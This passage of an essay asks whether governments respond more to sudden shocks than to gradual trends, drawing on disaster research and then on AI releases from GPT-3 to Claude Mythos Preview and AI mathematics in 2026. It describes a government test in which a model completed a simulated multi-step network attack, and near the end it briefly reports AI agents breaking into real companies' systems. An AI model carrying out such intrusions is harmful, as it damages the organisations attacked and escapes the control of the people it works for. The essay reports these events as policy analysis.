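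Slow change is safer in this model, but spreading the work out helps only if the team can handle the average rate. If more than five problems arrive every day, the team collapses even when they come at regular intervals. A steady stream of new AI models could overwhelm a regulator in the same way, even if no single release was a shock.

Threats can also narrow people's thinking. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) reviewed research on individuals, groups and whole organisations, and argued that under threat they tend to consider less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on familiar responses. These reactions can work well against a familiar threat but badly against a new one. The theory covers threats of all kinds, so it is only indirect evidence about sudden ones.

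Before the Challenger launch, engineers faced both a problem that had built up slowly and a sudden warning. Because the problem had grown gradually over years, NASA still had no analysis of how temperature affected the O-rings. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had been trying since October to get better data on how they behaved in the cold. Thiokol's engineers learned of the forecast early in the afternoon on the day before the launch, which gave them about six hours to produce an analysis. They presented their case that evening with some charts still handwritten.

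### The trouble with studying disasters

Most of this evidence comes from organisations that had already suffered a catastrophe, so it is hard to tell whether slow deterioration is especially dangerous or merely common. Among 1,000 projects, 900 might have problems that build up slowly and 100 might have problems that appear suddenly. If 1% of each group ends in disaster, investigators will find a slow build-up behind nine of the ten disasters, even though both kinds of problem are equally dangerous. To compare the two kinds, researchers would also need to study the 990 projects that survived.

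Vaughan acknowledges that researchers know less about organisations that began to slide and then recovered. NASA did act in time in one case, the cracked fuel duct. But the danger from the duct was also much clearer than that from the O-rings, so the case can't show whether suddenness made the difference.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators know which of the shuttle's many faults proved fatal and can pick out the warnings about it. Engineers at the time saw those warnings among many others, and something unexpected happened on every flight. Vaughan tried to reduce this bias by relying first on documents from before the accident. She told Times Higher Education that she expected people's later accounts to be "distorted by retrospection". Using earlier documents protects against faulty memories, but Vaughan still chose the case because it ended in disaster.

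A study of airlines avoids part of the selection problem, because it includes companies and years without accidents. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley analysed records from US airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after those of other airlines. They also became safer after near misses that showed clear signs of serious danger, but not after other near misses.

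The airline study compared obvious with less obvious danger, not fast with slow change, and none of the research described here follows organisations through slow and fast deterioration of the same size. Still, the study's result fits NASA's record of stopping flights over a cracked fuel duct but not over a charred seal. If what matters is how obvious the danger is, a slow trend could prompt action whenever it produces an event that people recognise as a narrow escape, and a sudden jump could prompt none if its danger is hard to see.

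## Do governments respond more to sudden events than to slow trends?

A government has to choose among far more problems than an agency like NASA does, and it can put off dealing with a slow trend for years. Sudden disasters usually get more attention and a faster response. But governments have also acted on slow trends, sometimes in bursts that look like reactions to a shock. Some of their fastest responses to disasters did little to prevent the next one.

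### Events that push a problem forward

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems need "a little push" before people in government pay attention to them. Officials see so many statistics that they may overlook a worsening trend. A focusing event, such as a crash or a flood, provides the push. In Kingdon's account, policy is most likely to change when this attention coincides with a favourable political mood and a solution that somebody has already worked out.

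Kingdon also counted powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences as focusing events, a definition that Birkland (2018) considers too broad. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, used a narrower one. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, must do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group, and must become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Birkland called these "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell beforehand how much political effect one will have. This approach avoids the circularity of defining an AI warning shot as an event that changes people's minds.

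Many potential focusing events lead to little policy change. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill with school shootings. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. On such divisive issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The paper also cites research suggesting that a single event is rarely enough, and that governments tend to act after several events have exposed the same weakness.

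Sudden events are politically easier to respond to, because officials can act on something nobody foresaw without admitting that they had neglected it. But DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp line between sudden events and worsening statistics. Case counts in the 2009 swine flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic rose so quickly that they affected governments much as a disaster would. A steep trend in AI capabilities might have a similar effect without any single jump.

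### How steady problems produce sudden policies

Policy often barely changes for years and then changes a lot at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, attribute this to scarce attention. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies compete to supply governments with information, so there is plenty of it, but leaders can attend to only a few issues at a time. Leaders also tend to judge each issue by one or two indicators and neglect the others. US officials had ample information about problems at Abu Ghraib, a prison in occupied Iraq, but treated it as irrelevant until photographs of the abuse appeared.

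Political institutions add friction because opponents can block a change until the pressure for it is strong. In Jones and Baumgartner's simulation, a government responds fully only when pressure passes a threshold. Below the threshold, it deals with a fraction of each new problem, and the rest carries over to the next period. The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers, in which a problem grows by one unit a year. The threshold is 5, and below it the government deals with a fifth of each year's growth.

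| Year | New growth | Pressure | Response | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

The government does 25 times as much in the sixth year as in the fifth, although the problem grew by the same amount in both years. Someone who saw only the response might look for a shock in the sixth year and would probably find one, because something newsworthy happens every year. Similarly, a burst of AI legislation would not prove that AI capabilities had just jumped.

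Slow growth still delays the response, but doesn't prevent it as long as the backlog doesn't fade. If the problem grew by two units a year, the burst would come in the third year, and if five units arrived at once, the government would respond fully straight away. If officials got used to half of the backlog every year, the pressure would level off at 1.8 and the burst would never come, as with a moving-baseline alarm. In Jones and Baumgartner's own version, pressure fades only when new signals point the other way.

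The simulation's input was a million random signals that followed a bell curve. When there was appreciable friction, the responses included many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. US federal budgets from 1947 to 2003 show a similar pattern. Spending on a typical programme grew by about 4% a year, but there were many more very small and very large changes than a bell curve would predict.

Jones and Baumgartner argue that outside events can't explain this pattern. They reason that the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, however uneven each one is, so a government that weighed many indicators evenly would produce bell-shaped policy changes. But wars and recessions move many indicators at once, so the inputs aren't independent. The budget data also combine stable programmes with volatile ones, which by itself produces more extreme values than a bell curve would.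 Kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values contribute to the spread, is 3 for any bell curve. If half the budget changes came from one programme and half from another with five times the standard deviation, the combined kurtosis would be about 5.6, even if each programme's changes followed a bell curve.

Friction also produced a less extreme pattern than the real budgets. Jones and Baumgartner suspected that this was partly because their model left out cascades, in which attention attracts more attention. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart later found that friction and cascades each contributed to bursts of political attention in Belgium. So a steady trend can produce a burst in the model, but we can't tell from the budget data how many real bursts began that way.

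### What gets on the evening news

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. The same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government gave the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, in a quieter week for news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, and its victims received aid.

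Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether this was a general pattern, using 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. They compared disasters that struck when the news was busy with disasters that struck when it was quiet. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would have been misleading, because the worst disasters attract both coverage and aid. They measured how busy the news was by the dates of the Olympic Games and by how long the networks spent on their top three stories, neither of which should affect how badly a foreign flood or earthquake hurts people.

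Disasters during the Olympics were about five percentage points less likely to make the news and six points less likely to receive US relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that, for disasters the networks would cover only in a quiet week, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. Other news drew the government's attention away from disasters that had killed hundreds, much as the flashes in the laboratory kept viewers from noticing changes.

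The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5% of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people to have the same chance of coverage as an eruption that killed one person.

The networks clearly preferred eruptions to food shortages, but the size of that preference, measured in deaths, is very uncertain. A tenfold rise in deaths increased the chance of coverage by only about ten percentage points. The ratio of 38,920 is roughly 4.6 tenfold rises, so it corresponds to a gap of about 46 points in the chance of coverage. If each tenfold rise had added 12 points instead of ten, the same gap would have given a ratio of about 7,000.

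Famines and eruptions differ in more than speed. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, observed that slow disasters offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". Fetzer and Garg (2025), who analysed 135 million articles from 123 countries, found that the media still favour earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over droughts and extreme temperatures. But floods, which can arrive in hours, also get less coverage, so suddenness alone doesn't explain which disasters the media cover.

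Slow disasters didn't always receive aid less often than sudden ones, either. The United States sent relief to 30% of droughts, compared with 27% of eruptions and 21% of earthquakes. The droughts were much deadlier on average, so these figures don't rule out a bias against them, but they show that officials often acted on a slow disaster that television had mostly ignored. Food shortages and epidemics received relief less often, in 13% and 12% of cases.

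### Crises that creep

In the early 1980s American politicians said little about AIDS, although it was killing many people. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020) call this a creeping crisis, a threat that develops gradually and gives early signs but is not adequately addressed by authorities. Another of their examples is organised crime in the Netherlands. Experts had warned about it for years, but politicians did not call for a broad response until the day after a key witness's lawyer was murdered in 2019.

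A creeping crisis gives a government time to act, but the time is useless if nobody feels any urgency. Boin and colleagues suggest that dealing with a symptom can make things worse, because attention fades while the cause continues. Politicians may also avoid calling a slow problem a crisis, since people would ask why they hadn't acted earlier. Sometimes a society understands the warning but accepts the danger because people depend on its cause, such as cheap antibiotics or petrol cars.

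Boin and colleagues' definition of a creeping crisis includes an inadequate response, so a slow threat that a government deals with properly doesn't count as one. Cases chosen this way can show how governments neglect gradual problems, but not how often they do.

### Fast responses to a worm and a virus

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It reached up to 6,000 of the network's roughly 60,000 machines and clogged computers at most of the main US research centres. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days.

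The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the network's beginnings, responded quickly to the worm. William Scherlis at DARPA wrote a memo proposing a national team to deal with such attacks. Twelve days after the worm appeared, a senior DARPA official and the head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University agreed to create one, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December, within six weeks of the worm. Other emergency teams soon followed (National Academies, *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams*).

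The Morris worm of 1988 prompted a government response that the internet's rapid growth had not. The number of host computers grew from about 200 in 1982 to more than 60,000 by early 1989, doubling roughly every ten months. Five federal agencies had formed a committee in 1987 to coordinate their networks and cut costs, but no one was in charge of security across the whole internet. Congress had passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act two years before the worm, although the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) dates cybersecurity as a government concern to the day after it.

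The team was also easy to create. DARPA already sponsored the institute that housed it, so creating it didn't require a new law, and the team could build on the informal network of experts who had just beaten the worm. Stronger measures came more slowly. Seven months after the worm, Congress's auditor, GAO (1989), reported that the internet still had no central body for security. In later break-ins, intruders had used a known software flaw. In one case the supplier hadn't provided a fix, and in another the site hadn't installed it.

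COVID-19 was a much greater shock, though researchers dispute whether it was sudden. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it wasn't a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread worldwide over weeks. Boin and colleagues class it as a creeping crisis. Once the danger was obvious, governments moved quickly. The US Congress passed a relief package of about $2.2 trillion in March 2020, just over two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. By the end of the year, regulators had authorised the first vaccines to pass large trials.

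Governments' efforts to prevent another pandemic were much weaker. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left its rules for sharing virus samples and vaccines to later talks. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. In August 2025 this research was continuing with few restrictions worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. The book argues that even a small chance that a laboratory leak caused the pandemic should have been enough for a ban. People who believe the virus came from animals have less reason to draw that lesson, and the dispute over its origin has made the issue more partisan.

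A shock can also speed up a policy that has little to do with what caused the shock. Some US officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the attacks gave them an opportunity, although the plotters had mostly been based in Afghanistan. This fits Kingdon's point that a crisis tends to benefit whoever has a solution ready. DeLeo and colleagues warn that even a law that addresses the right problem doesn't prove that a government has learned anything, because many such laws only give more money to existing programmes.

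### Was the ozone hole a shock?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would gradually destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured the predicted loss. Public concern then faded, and in the early 1980s world production began to rise again as other uses grew. This resembles the pattern Boin and colleagues describe, in which treating a symptom relieves the pressure to deal with its cause.

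In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further talks on ozone depletion but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station each October had fallen by roughly a third. The loss had built up over about a decade, and they could recognise it because they had records from the 1950s to compare against. But the public learned of the "ozone hole" all at once. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

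Governments had already planned the treaty talks before the ozone hole was discovered. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the hole had little influence on the talks because scientists didn't yet know what had caused it. Still, the negotiators knew about it, and it must have made ozone loss seem less hypothetical. Its influence is clearer after 1987, when measurements tied the hole to CFCs. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. So the discovery probably did more to tighten the limits than to start the negotiations, and it had its greatest effect once scientists could explain it.

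Ozone depletion was also an easier problem than most, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and substitutes were within reach. The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, whereas DARPA announced its response team in less than six weeks. But the treaty addressed the cause of the problem. Although its first version was too weak to protect the ozone layer, it required regular scientific reviews so that members could tighten the limits. Governments were able to strengthen it because the damage was building up over decades.

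## Which AI advances drew an institutional response?

Of six well-known AI advances between 2020 and 2026, governments responded most to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. None of these was clearly a large jump in general ability, but each convinced many people that something had suddenly changed. AI progress has sometimes come to public attention all at once, as the ozone hole did after a decade of damage. Governments reacted much less when the pace of AI progress itself more than doubled in late 2024.

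### How far above trend was each advance?

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of general ability. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The best score rose by about 6 points a year until the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then it has risen by about 14 points a year.

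Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests, but none in a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other abilities may have improved more slowly.

A model's lead over the trend, in months, is

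months ahead = 12 × (model's score − trend score) / points gained per year

GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, almost exactly on the trend of 150.1. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, when the trend was 123.0, which put it about six months ahead. But its true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 120.8 to 130.1. The trend line also starts with GPT-4, so nobody could have drawn it at the time.

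METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives a rough guide to earlier models. It put GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds. If that horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's later estimate of the long-run rate, it would have reached about ten seconds by the time GPT-3 appeared, compared with an actual figure of nine. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, would have been at nearly two minutes but was at 36 seconds. GPT-4 would have been at six and a half minutes and was at about five. By this measure, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to trend, and GPT-3.5 was well below it.

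The table compares the six advances over the six months after each appeared. OpenAI began publishing the mathematics results in bulk on 6 October 2026, so only two months had passed for them by early December.

| Advance | Compared with the trend | Who could see it | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Close to trend | Researchers, and developers on a waiting list | OpenAI screened users; Microsoft licensed the model | No notable measure aimed at it |
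| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Below trend | Almost anyone with an internet connection | Google and Microsoft hurried out rivals | Italy blocked it for four weeks; EU lawmakers drafted stricter duties for the makers of such models |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Between on trend and six months ahead | Paying users, and the public through the news | Seven companies promised the White House to test models before release | The UK set up an expert taskforce; China regulated generative AI |
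| GPT-5 (August 2025) | On trend | Hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users | OpenAI brought back an older model that users missed | No notable measure aimed at it |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | One or two months ahead in general, about seven at exploiting software flaws | Selected organisations, and the public through the news | Anthropic restricted access and paid for partners to search their code | US officials met Anthropic; the president issued an order on vetting models |
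| AI mathematics (autumn 2026) | Far above the historical rate of solving famous problems | Everyone in outline, but only specialists in detail | Companies published more results | No notable measure aimed at it so far |

### A modest step that anyone could try

OpenAI built ChatGPT on technology that developers had been able to pay for since March 2022. It trained the model to hold a conversation, added a chat interface, and let people use it for free. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release.

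ChatGPT shocked even specialists. Putera quotes the language researcher Iz Beltagy, who recalled that many of the problems his colleagues were working on "just disappeared" in a day. Another researcher, R. Thomas McCoy, said that ChatGPT had made entire types of academic research uninteresting or impractical. These researchers had followed the earlier models more closely than almost anyone. They may have underestimated those models, or the training for conversation may have improved ChatGPT in ways the benchmarks didn't measure. In the second case, ChatGPT was a bigger technical step than its scores suggest.

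The EU's AI Act allows an unusually close comparison of the institutional responses to GPT-3 and ChatGPT. European officials were drafting the law when GPT-3 came out, but their proposal left out general-purpose models. The law was still under negotiation when ChatGPT came out, and in May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament backed detailed duties for the makers of foundation models, the large models that products like ChatGPT run on. The final law included rules for general-purpose models.

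National governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI in 2021, so ChatGPT was not responsible for the whole change. They adopted a joint position that covered it on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so they must have written that text beforehand. ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter and harder to drop. It could do so partly because the EU was already negotiating a suitable law, which fits Kingdon's account of how a crisis helps whoever has a solution ready. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, the EU would have had to reopen a finished law.

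Companies reacted even faster, but mostly by speeding up their AI work. The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within a day of each other. They were responding to a competitor and a commercial opportunity. A highly visible advance can therefore speed up capability gains while also drawing governments' attention to them.

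GPT-4 was released less than four months after ChatGPT, so much of the response was to both advances. This includes the White House's meeting with the heads of four AI companies in May 2023. GPT-4 also prompted one separate demand, an open letter asking developers to stop training anything more powerful for six months, but no leading company agreed.

No public model beat GPT-4's score on Epoch AI's index for 50 weeks, until Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.3 points in February 2024. During those weeks, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act. Governments were most active while the top score was not rising, probably because they took most of a year to turn the alarm of early 2023 into policy.

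### Fast progress that looked like a stall

The largest jump on the index came in December 2024, when OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scored 142.7, while the trend for older kinds of model stood at 134.3. By the formula above, o1 was about 16 months ahead of that trend. The governor of California vetoed a major AI safety bill in September 2024, less than three weeks after OpenAI released a preview of o1. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order. Both decisions had political causes unrelated to o1, but they show that the jump didn't push governments towards regulation.

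In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which caused more commotion than o1 even though it scored three points lower, at 139.7. R1 was free to download, the company said it had been cheap to develop, and users could read its reasoning. Within days the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single session, and several governments restricted DeepSeek's app. Officials were mainly concerned about Chinese access to data and about competition, so the reaction had little to do with what reasoning models could do.

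GPT-5 scored 24 points above GPT-4, which had scored only about 13 points above a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Yet by the time GPT-5 arrived, many people thought that AI progress was slowing. Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, since the leading models were clustering around similar scores.

People saw the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in small steps. Nine other models set new records on the index in between, so the ten steps averaged 2.4 points each. GPT-5 itself beat the previous record, which OpenAI had set two months earlier, by 2.5 points. Someone who compared GPT-5 with the last model they had tried had little reason to be impressed, although they would have seen a large difference if they had compared it with their notes from 2023.

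OpenAI's naming also raised expectations. GPT-4 had been a big improvement on anything the public had used, so people expected as much from GPT-5. If OpenAI had given that name to one of its earlier reasoning models, the same technical progress might have looked like a leap.

Garrison Lovely argued in *Time* in January 2025 that AI progress was becoming invisible to the public because the gains were in skills most people never test, such as advanced mathematics and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave some support for this in August 2025. He said that on a given day before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had used a reasoning model, the kind of model behind the faster trend.

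This explanation has a weakness, however. GPT-5 should have been a large and sudden improvement for users who had never tried a reasoning model. Many of them instead complained that OpenAI had taken away GPT-4o, an older model whose manner they preferred, and OpenAI restored it to paying users within days. They had noticed a change, but they cared about the model's personality, which the index doesn't measure.

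The belief that AI had plateaued persisted after GPT-5. In spring 2026, Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that most people were still debating whether AI had stalled, while people in Silicon Valley were debating whether its growth was exponential or faster. Even so, in September 2025, when GPT-5 supposedly showed a stall, California enacted a law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators had started working on it before GPT-5, and no single model had prompted it. This is some evidence that institutions can respond to gradual progress, though the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

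### A danger that its developer announced

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but refused to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, including major technology companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable model. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

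The restriction was the developer's own institutional response, and it took effect on the day most people first heard of the danger. Anthropic could act this quickly because it had tested the model in private and needed nobody's permission to hold it back. Governments took longer. President Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's AI order at the start of his term, issued an executive order on vetting AI models in June, after meetings between Anthropic and US officials.

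Mythos was a fairly ordinary step in general ability. *How good is Mythos?* (2026), an analysis of the public test results, estimated that it scored between 160.4 and 161.5 on Epoch AI's index, one or two months ahead of trend. Mythos was five to seven months ahead on Anthropic's own version of the index, but that version compared it only with other Anthropic models. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the original index, so it may partly have been catching up. It may also have made an unusually large and expensive model, which would bring future gains forward without permanently raising the rate of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, a cheaper model that Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos, was back near the company's earlier trend.

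METR's time horizons can't show how large an advance Mythos was. The Decoder reported that an early version of Mythos was the first model to pass 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 14 hours two months earlier, so a score of "more than 16" could mean a small improvement or an enormous one.

The evidence of a jump in hacking ability is stronger, but most of it came after Anthropic had acted. In April the main independent evidence was *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which described a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had come close, completing 28 steps in its best attempt.

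Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps and Mythos completed 32, a small difference in score, but only Mythos took over the network. In the climate experiment, a yes-or-no record of whether the lake froze had the same effect, making steady warming look sudden. Here the yes-or-no result may also be the more useful one, since an attacker who completes 28 of 32 steps hasn't taken control. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

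In May, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the available hacking tests and put the model less than a month ahead of trend. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in late April, seemed to be slightly further ahead. Epoch AI did not arrive at its estimate of seven months ahead for Mythos and about three for GPT-5.5 until June. Some of the early comparisons had relied on tests that were too easy and had also used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos. So for two months the public measurements showed little sign of the jump that seemed to justify Glasswing.

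Mythos's advantage is less certain at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged it as good at finding them as elite human researchers. But in curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already searched the code with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos may help in this work mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter.

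Some observers think the level of capability mattered, not the size of the jump. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that Mythos didn't break the trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but had crossed a level at which hacking ability became frightening. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, also saw a dangerous threshold effect. If they are right, Anthropic responded to the level of danger and not to the speed of change, as a fixed-baseline alarm would. A slower rise to the same level should then have produced the same response, only later.

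GPT-5.5 raises a problem for that reading. In April and May it looked about as capable as Mythos on the public hacking tests, and its most powerful version scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's general index, at least as high as the outside estimates for Mythos. OpenAI still released it widely, 16 days after Anthropic announced its restrictions on Mythos. The later tests show that Mythos was better at exploiting flaws, which may justify the difference in treatment, but outsiders couldn't have known that from the scores they had. They reacted to Mythos largely because Anthropic had told them it was dangerous and had given up early sales to back its judgment.

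### Mathematics and a change of mind

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the AI had fully solved 63% of them and special cases of another 27%. A computer had checked complete proofs for 42%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. On 20 November an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's internal models.

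djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had fallen in the previous six months. The answer was 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. By AI Impacts' method of measuring jumps in years of progress, this one exceeds 30 years, which is far more than any measure suggests for ChatGPT or Mythos.

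The number of problems an AI has solved can rise sharply even when its ability improves steadily. An AI might face 4,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve. If it starts 3.5 standard deviations below the average problem, gains half a standard deviation every quarter, and can solve every problem easier than its own level, its total in successive quarters would be about 1, 5, 25, 91, 267 and 635. Most people would miss the first few solutions, then describe the progress as a revolution a year later.

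AI had been making visible progress in mathematics for some time. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) traces this progress from 2023, when models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, to 2025, when they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Early in 2026, AI began to solve minor open problems. In the autumn, it solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

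Yet the results stunned even professional mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens says he had considered one of the new theorems "complete science fiction" and now expects mathematics to change massively. Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated.

Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, changed his forecasts well beyond mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He reasons that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI excels at, because researchers can test whether a new method works without a deep theory of why.

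Patel also had more direct evidence of the automation of AI research. Anthropic had reported that its models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Yet he describes the explosion in mathematics as a really important reason for his change of mind. Progress on a few famous problems may have persuaded him in a way that a company's internal statistics could not.

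Patel concedes that AI progress has favoured tasks with easily checked answers, such as finding counterexamples, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's view that AI shows little sign of asking profound new questions. The data don't support Patel's remark about counterexamples, which made up 21% of OpenAI's results, according to Leech and colleagues. In djbinder's larger sample of 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI solutions and a quarter of human ones. Ord's point is harder to test. Patel answers that AI companies mostly need solutions to well-defined problems anyway.

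Institutions have done less than individuals. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release and objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that people widely mocked the statement. Aaronson would rather see mathematicians and computer scientists press AI companies to slow down and prevent a catastrophe. Members of Congress released the draft SAFE AI Act in December, but by then AI agents had also broken into real companies' systems, which gave lawmakers a more obvious reason to act.

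Governments would understandably respond less to mathematics than to Mythos, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms nobody. To treat the proof as a warning sign, an official has to infer that an AI with such abilities could soon improve AI itself, and that this would be dangerous. An official can see the danger of a model that breaks into computer networks without making those inferences. Everyone may therefore notice a very large jump in capability, which is the first stage of a response, while few people reach the second stage of interpreting it as a danger.

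### Did the measured jump or the perceived one matter more?

In these cases, the perceived jump predicts government action better than the measured jump in general ability. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mythos all struck people as sudden advances, and all drew a substantial response. GPT-3 impressed few people outside the field and GPT-5 disappointed many, and neither drew much response. Advances in mathematics are the exception so far. On measured ability, ChatGPT was below trend but still drew a response, while o1 was far above trend and drew almost none.

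However, the choice of measure matters a great deal. Mythos was close to trend in general ability but well ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, which the response was mostly about. Someone who used only the general index would call the response an overreaction. A measure of the specific danger might predict responses much better than a general one, but nobody had such a measure for most of the six advances at the time.

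Judgments of how big a jump people perceived are also somewhat circular. ChatGPT seems like a shock in retrospect partly because governments and companies reacted so strongly. Researchers could avoid this by judging the perceived jump only from evidence from the first week after a release, such as news coverage, search traffic or changes in published forecasts, and then checking what governments did later.

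Politics and timing, rather than speed, could explain much of the pattern. GPT-3 came out in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials had little attention for AI. ChatGPT came out while the EU had a law open for amendment. GPT-5 appeared under a US administration that wanted fewer rules for AI, and Mythos appeared under the same administration after another eight months of progress. Officials had also heard years of argument about AI by the time of the later advances, so governments might have responded to Mythos in 2026 in ways they would not have in 2020.

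Six cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose three of the six drew a large response. A trait that was true of three advances but had no influence on governments would match those three by chance one time in 20. Anyone who tried ten such unrelated traits would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one perfect match. There are also fewer than six independent cases, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew much of the same response.

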